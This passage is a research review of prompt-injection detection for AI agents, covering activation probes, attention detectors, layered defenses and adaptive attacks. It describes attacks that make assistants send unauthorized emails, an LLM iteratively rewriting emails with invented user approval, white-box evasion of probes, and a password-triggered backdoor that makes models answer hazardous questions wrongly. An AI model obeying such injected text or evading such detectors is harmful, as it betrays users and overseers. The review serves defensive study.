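The organizers also tried newly generated attacks, which succeeded 18% of the time on GPT-5.4-mini and 2% on GPT-5.2. These results mostly concern one kind of harm, making the assistant send an unauthorized email. A model that has become better at resisting such attacks might still follow an instruction to slant a summary or put a dangerous link in its answer, and the contest offers little evidence about those risks.

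Even a 2% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can send many emails. If each email had an independent 2% chance of working, someone who sent 50 different ones would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and a mail service might notice the earlier ones, but the attacker could send each email to a different employee of the same company.

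## How does detection from activations compare with other defenses?

TaskTracker separates attacks from clean text with a weighted sum, which doesn't explain what an attack changes inside the model. Fay and colleagues studied those changes with persistent homology, which measures the shape of a cloud of points at several scales. Other researchers have since tested whether signals inside the model still reveal attacks on AI agents, and have questioned whether any detector can be enough.

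### The shape of activations under attack

The method represents each of thousands of prompts as a point whose coordinates are the last token's activations at a given layer. It connects every pair of points closer than some distance, fills in a triangle wherever three points are all connected, and gradually increases the distance. As the distance grows, separate clusters merge, and loops form around gaps and later fill in. The method records the distances at which each cluster or loop appears and disappears.

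For example, four points at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 start as four clusters. At distance 1 the sides connect, leaving one cluster and one loop. At about 1.41 the diagonals connect, triangles fill the square, and the loop disappears.

Fay and colleagues applied this to TaskTracker's test data for the same six models. At each of five layers, they drew 64 clouds of 4,096 clean examples and 64 clouds of 4,096 poisoned ones. The poisoned clouds were generally more spread out and had fewer loops, which formed at larger distances and lasted longer. They call this "topological compression". The name is slightly confusing because the points are farther apart and only the variety of small-scale structure shrinks. Exceptions included Llama-3 70B, where the number of loops rose at some layers and fell at others, and layer 32 of both Phi-3 3.8B and Mixtral 8x7B, where one trend reversed.

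A logistic regression on summary statistics perfectly separated clean clouds from poisoned ones for every model. Each cloud was a group of 4,096 examples, so this doesn't mean the method can classify a single email perfectly. There were also only about 31,000 examples of each kind, so 64 groups must use each example about eight times on average, and the training and test groups shared many examples.

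A bigger concern is that most of the clean and poisoned test examples came from different collections, so the clouds might have had different shapes even without any attacks. Unlike TaskTracker's probe, the classifier of clouds was trained on these examples and could have learned that difference. A small check on contest emails avoids this problem by using 100 clean counterparts written by a language model. In that check, the clean cloud had 12 loops and the attack cloud had 4, but the attack cloud also started with fewer clusters (50 against 64), which tends to reduce the number of loops.

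The team also built a kind of backdoor into Mistral 7B and Llama-3 8B by fine-tuning them to answer questions about hazardous subjects wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. The statistics again perfectly separated prompts with the password from those without it. But the direction of the main difference changed between layers in Mistral 7B, and the pattern faded in the later layers of Llama-3 8B. The evidence that prompt injection and backdoors share one signature is therefore weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

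The method is more useful for studying attacks than for detecting them. Analyzing each cloud took about 37 seconds on a high-end graphics processor. A simple linear classifier reached 99.5% accuracy on single examples at Mistral 7B's first layer. Fay and colleagues present the two approaches as complementary.

They also found that, in the middle layers, activations were more locally spread out for attacks that the model followed or ignored than for clean text, while activations for attacks that it refused fell in a tighter region. TaskTracker's distances had differed little between these outcomes, so the activations may contain information about what the model will do that TaskTracker doesn't use.

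### Shortcuts in later probes

Much of the later research uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out multi-step banking, office, Slack and travel tasks while attackers plant instructions in its tools' outputs. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. At each model's best layer, the probes had a ROC AUC of 0.934 to 0.979 on applications, attacks and system prompts that were all absent from training.

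Kale and Vishwanath showed that high scores on this kind of test can be misleading. Without using the model, they trained a classifier on seven facts about the conversation, such as the number of messages so far and the length of the latest tool output. It scored between 0.91 and 0.98 because the benchmark's attacks arrive at predictable moments and usually make the text longer. Holding back some applications for testing doesn't expose this shortcut, because it works in those applications too.

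They then compared each attack with two harmless texts: one from the same moment in the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice formatted like the injection. In familiar applications, probes trained with Dong and colleagues' method wrongly flagged a median of 80% of the first kind and 98% of the second. Adding such texts to the training data and using a slightly different classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11%. But in unfamiliar applications, the improved probe caught only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard one.

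Kale and Vishwanath didn't test TaskTracker. Its subtraction and paired training data should make it less prone to these shortcuts, but that data contained nothing like the harmless notices, so TaskTracker might still flag a harmless announcement that is formatted like an attack.

The added training data also helped a simple text classifier. With a threshold set on the new application's own traffic, the classifier caught 87% of successful attacks and the improved probe caught 74%. With a threshold carried over from other applications, the classifier caught 38% and the probe caught 82%. The probe's advantage in this test was a threshold that still worked in a new application, which matters to a company that can't recalibrate its detector for every product.

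Detectors can also use a model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. One such detector, Attention Tracker, flags an input when too little attention goes to the user's instruction. In *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, Kawasaki and Lee measured an average ROC AUC of 0.97 on short, single-message attacks but only 0.57 on AgentDojo, where tool outputs are long. The AgentDojo figure is imprecise because they had only 51 examples.

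An ordinary probe on last-layer activations, trained on LLMail-Inject emails, scored 0.99 on other emails from that dataset and 0.59 on AgentDojo. TaskTracker's deltas may work better on new kinds of data than raw activations do, but a detector that scores well on email may not protect an agent that books travel.

### Attempted and successful attacks

TaskTracker flags text that the model seems to register as an instruction, whether or not the attack works. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, tested five other ways of reading a model's internals and scored successful and unsuccessful attacks separately. One was the detector from *PIShield* (2025), a linear probe that, like TaskTracker's, learns to recognize the presence of an injection. These are the ROC AUC scores for that probe and for Attention Tracker:

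| Detector | Model | Successful attacks | Unsuccessful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| PIShield | Gemma 4 26B | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| Attention Tracker | Qwen3.6-35B | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Attention Tracker | Gemma 4 26B | 0.887 | 0.636 |

The PIShield probe was worse at catching the attacks that did harm. If TaskTracker had the same weakness, its overall score would overstate its protection. The contest emails offer some evidence that it did not, since those the detectors caught were more likely to trigger the email tool than those they missed. Gupta and Tembey had also replaced some failed attacks with versions rewritten until they worked, which may have made the successful attacks less blatant. Attention Tracker did much better here than on AgentDojo, perhaps because these prompts clearly separated the user's task from the external content.

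A probe can detect an attack in a model's early layers, well before the layers that determine whether the model obeys. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found that a probe could recognize attacks with at least 80% accuracy from the first layer onwards. They then replaced the activations at one layer with the average from runs in which the model had resisted. This changed almost nothing in early layers, but in late layers it reversed the model's compliance in 77% to 92% of cases. These attacks were in the user's own message. For instructions inside retrieved documents, the replacement worked no better than a random vector of the same size, so the finding may not apply to indirect injection. The team also found that an attacker with full access to the model can sharply lower a probe's recall, although *PIShield* reports few misses in a similar test.

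*BASIS* (2026) uses two attention-based probes, one to detect whether an injection is present and another to predict whether the model will follow it. An application can then answer normally when the model is predicted to resist the injection. In tests on six models, this substantially reduced unnecessary refusals.

*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) makes the same distinction without access to the model. It reads a log of the agent's tool calls and labels each step as benign, as the entry point of an injection, as hijacked, or as a failed injection. It raised no alarm on any of 218 attacks that the agent had resisted, and it found the exact entry point in 98.7% of successful attacks. The logs are synthetic and come from a single generator, so real logs may be harder to label. DriftNet also looks for actions the agent has already taken, so it can't block the first harmful one.

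Before an agent acts, it's safer to flag attempted injections, as TaskTracker does, because a model that doesn't follow an injected instruction on one run may follow it on another. DriftNet's labels are more useful after the agent has acted, when someone has to work out which actions to undo.

### What each defense needs and costs

| Defense | What it needs | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
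| Text classifier | The text and examples of attacks | A small extra model | Unfamiliar wording |
| LLM judge | The text and a prompt | Another call to a language model | A text that persuades the judge |
| Spotlighting | Control of the prompt | Little computation, but some markings can make the task harder | The model ignores the warning |
| Training | The model's weights | Training, and sometimes less useful behavior | Attacks unlike the training examples |
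| Activation probe | The model's activations and examples of attacks | Little if it reuses existing activations | Shortcuts, unfamiliar applications |
| System limits | Control of what the agent may do | Blocked tasks or requests for approval | Harm within the permitted actions |

Checking false alarms can take longer than running the detector. Kale and Vishwanath consider a probe that sends suspicious text to a slower LLM check, which takes about a second. At the default threshold, the standard probe would send 315,000 of every million tool outputs for a second check, which adds up to about 88 hours of checking. The version with better training data would send 74,000, which adds up to about 21 hours. They report that Anthropic already runs injection probes on tool outputs across many of its products.

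A probe can also trigger a response other than blocking. When the probe's score was high, Dong and colleagues inserted a short piece of anti-injection reasoning at the start of the model's reasoning. On difficult AgentDojo tasks, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on Qwen3.5-27B. The models' activations had already contained signs of the attack, but the models hadn't reliably acted on them.

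Training a model to ignore instructions in data may make it worse at reporting them. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave 4,300 LLMail-Inject attacks to Meta SecAlign and to the Llama model it is based on. Neither sent an unauthorized email. But when the user also asked for a warning about suspicious content, Llama flagged 89.8% of the attacks and SecAlign only 54.6%.

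System limits restrict what the agent can do, whatever it has read. In some designs, the agent must commit to a plan before it reads any outside data. An assistant asked to summarize the inbox would plan only to read and summarize, so an email couldn't add a step that forwards a password. This doesn't work if the user says "do what Maria asks in her last email", because the assistant has to read the email before it can plan.

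In July 2025 Microsoft described using several of these defenses together. It uses carefully written system prompts and spotlighting to prevent injections, and Prompt Shields to detect them. Prompt Shields alerts can go to a customer's security team. Microsoft assumes that some attacks will get through both kinds of defense, so it also limits the damage they can do. Customers can restrict which files Copilot may read, and Microsoft blocks known ways of leaking data, such as images that load from an attacker's server. Some actions also need the user's approval. For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it.

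Microsoft lists TaskTracker under "Foundational research", separately from the techniques it says it uses, so its account gives no reason to think TaskTracker protects Copilot. The same list includes FIDES, a system that tracks which data is untrusted and restricts what that data can influence. Microsoft prefers deterministic defenses where possible, but says nobody yet knows how to detect injections deterministically.

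### Can detection be enough?

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that detection "cannot guarantee task integrity" when the attacker controls the text that the detector examines. The attacker can keep the same goal and change whatever the detector responds to. The paper tests seven defenses, including spotlighting, text classifiers and SecAlign, on a small Qwen model. The strongest fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because the adaptive attacks ran on 40 cases chosen for being vulnerable and the fixed ones on 420.

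None of the seven defenses was an activation probe. TaskTracker partly addresses the objection by comparing the external text with the user's request, which the attacker can't change, but the attacker still writes the text that produces the delta. He et al. instead train the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's task. This kept the success rate of every adaptive attack they tried below 10%.

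Abdelnabi, who is also a joint first author of the TaskTracker paper, goes further in a paper with Bagdasarian. They think separating instructions from data is reasonable for simple uses but will address a shrinking share of attacks as agents become more autonomous. For example, an email may say that the department head has approved a travel refund. That isn't an instruction, and whether the agent should pay depends on whether it's true.

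Suppose the agent can't check whether the claim is true. It has the same evidence either way, so it must pay the refund with the same probability, p. It carries out the attack with probability p when the claim is false, and withholds a legitimate refund with probability 1 − p when the claim is true. These two error probabilities add up to 1, so any policy that reduces one increases the other.

A probe that reads a model's activations can't tell apart two cases with the same input. The same input produces the same activations, so the probe gives both cases the same score.

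The argument applies only when the agent can't tell the two cases apart, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't prove that such situations will always exist. A digital signature, a company record or a question to the user could settle whether the department head approved the refund. But each check covers only some claims, and an agent that keeps asking the user is no longer very autonomous.

Their experiments suggest that false context is already a practical problem. A language model wrote emails to an assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, revising each one for up to 15 rounds. It got the assistant to send an unauthorized email in 96.7% of cases, compared with under 1% for unrevised emails, often by inventing evidence that the user had approved it. The successful emails worked 63% of the time on GPT-5.4 without changes.

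In another test, Meta's Prompt Guard classifiers had to distinguish emails that falsely claimed authority from similar emails that didn't. They scored 0.43 and 0.59, close to chance. The test put them at a disadvantage because they saw only the email, and whether the claimed authority was real depended on what the user had authorized. A detector that also considers the user's request might do better, but the paper doesn't report testing one.

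These are good reasons not to let a detector alone decide whether an agent can move money or send private files. Detection is still worth having, because permissions can't prevent every kind of harm. An assistant that can't send anything could still follow a hidden instruction in an email to leave a competitor's offer out of a summary, and a detector might catch that instruction. If the email contained no instruction but gave a false price for the competitor's offer, neither the detector nor the permissions would help.
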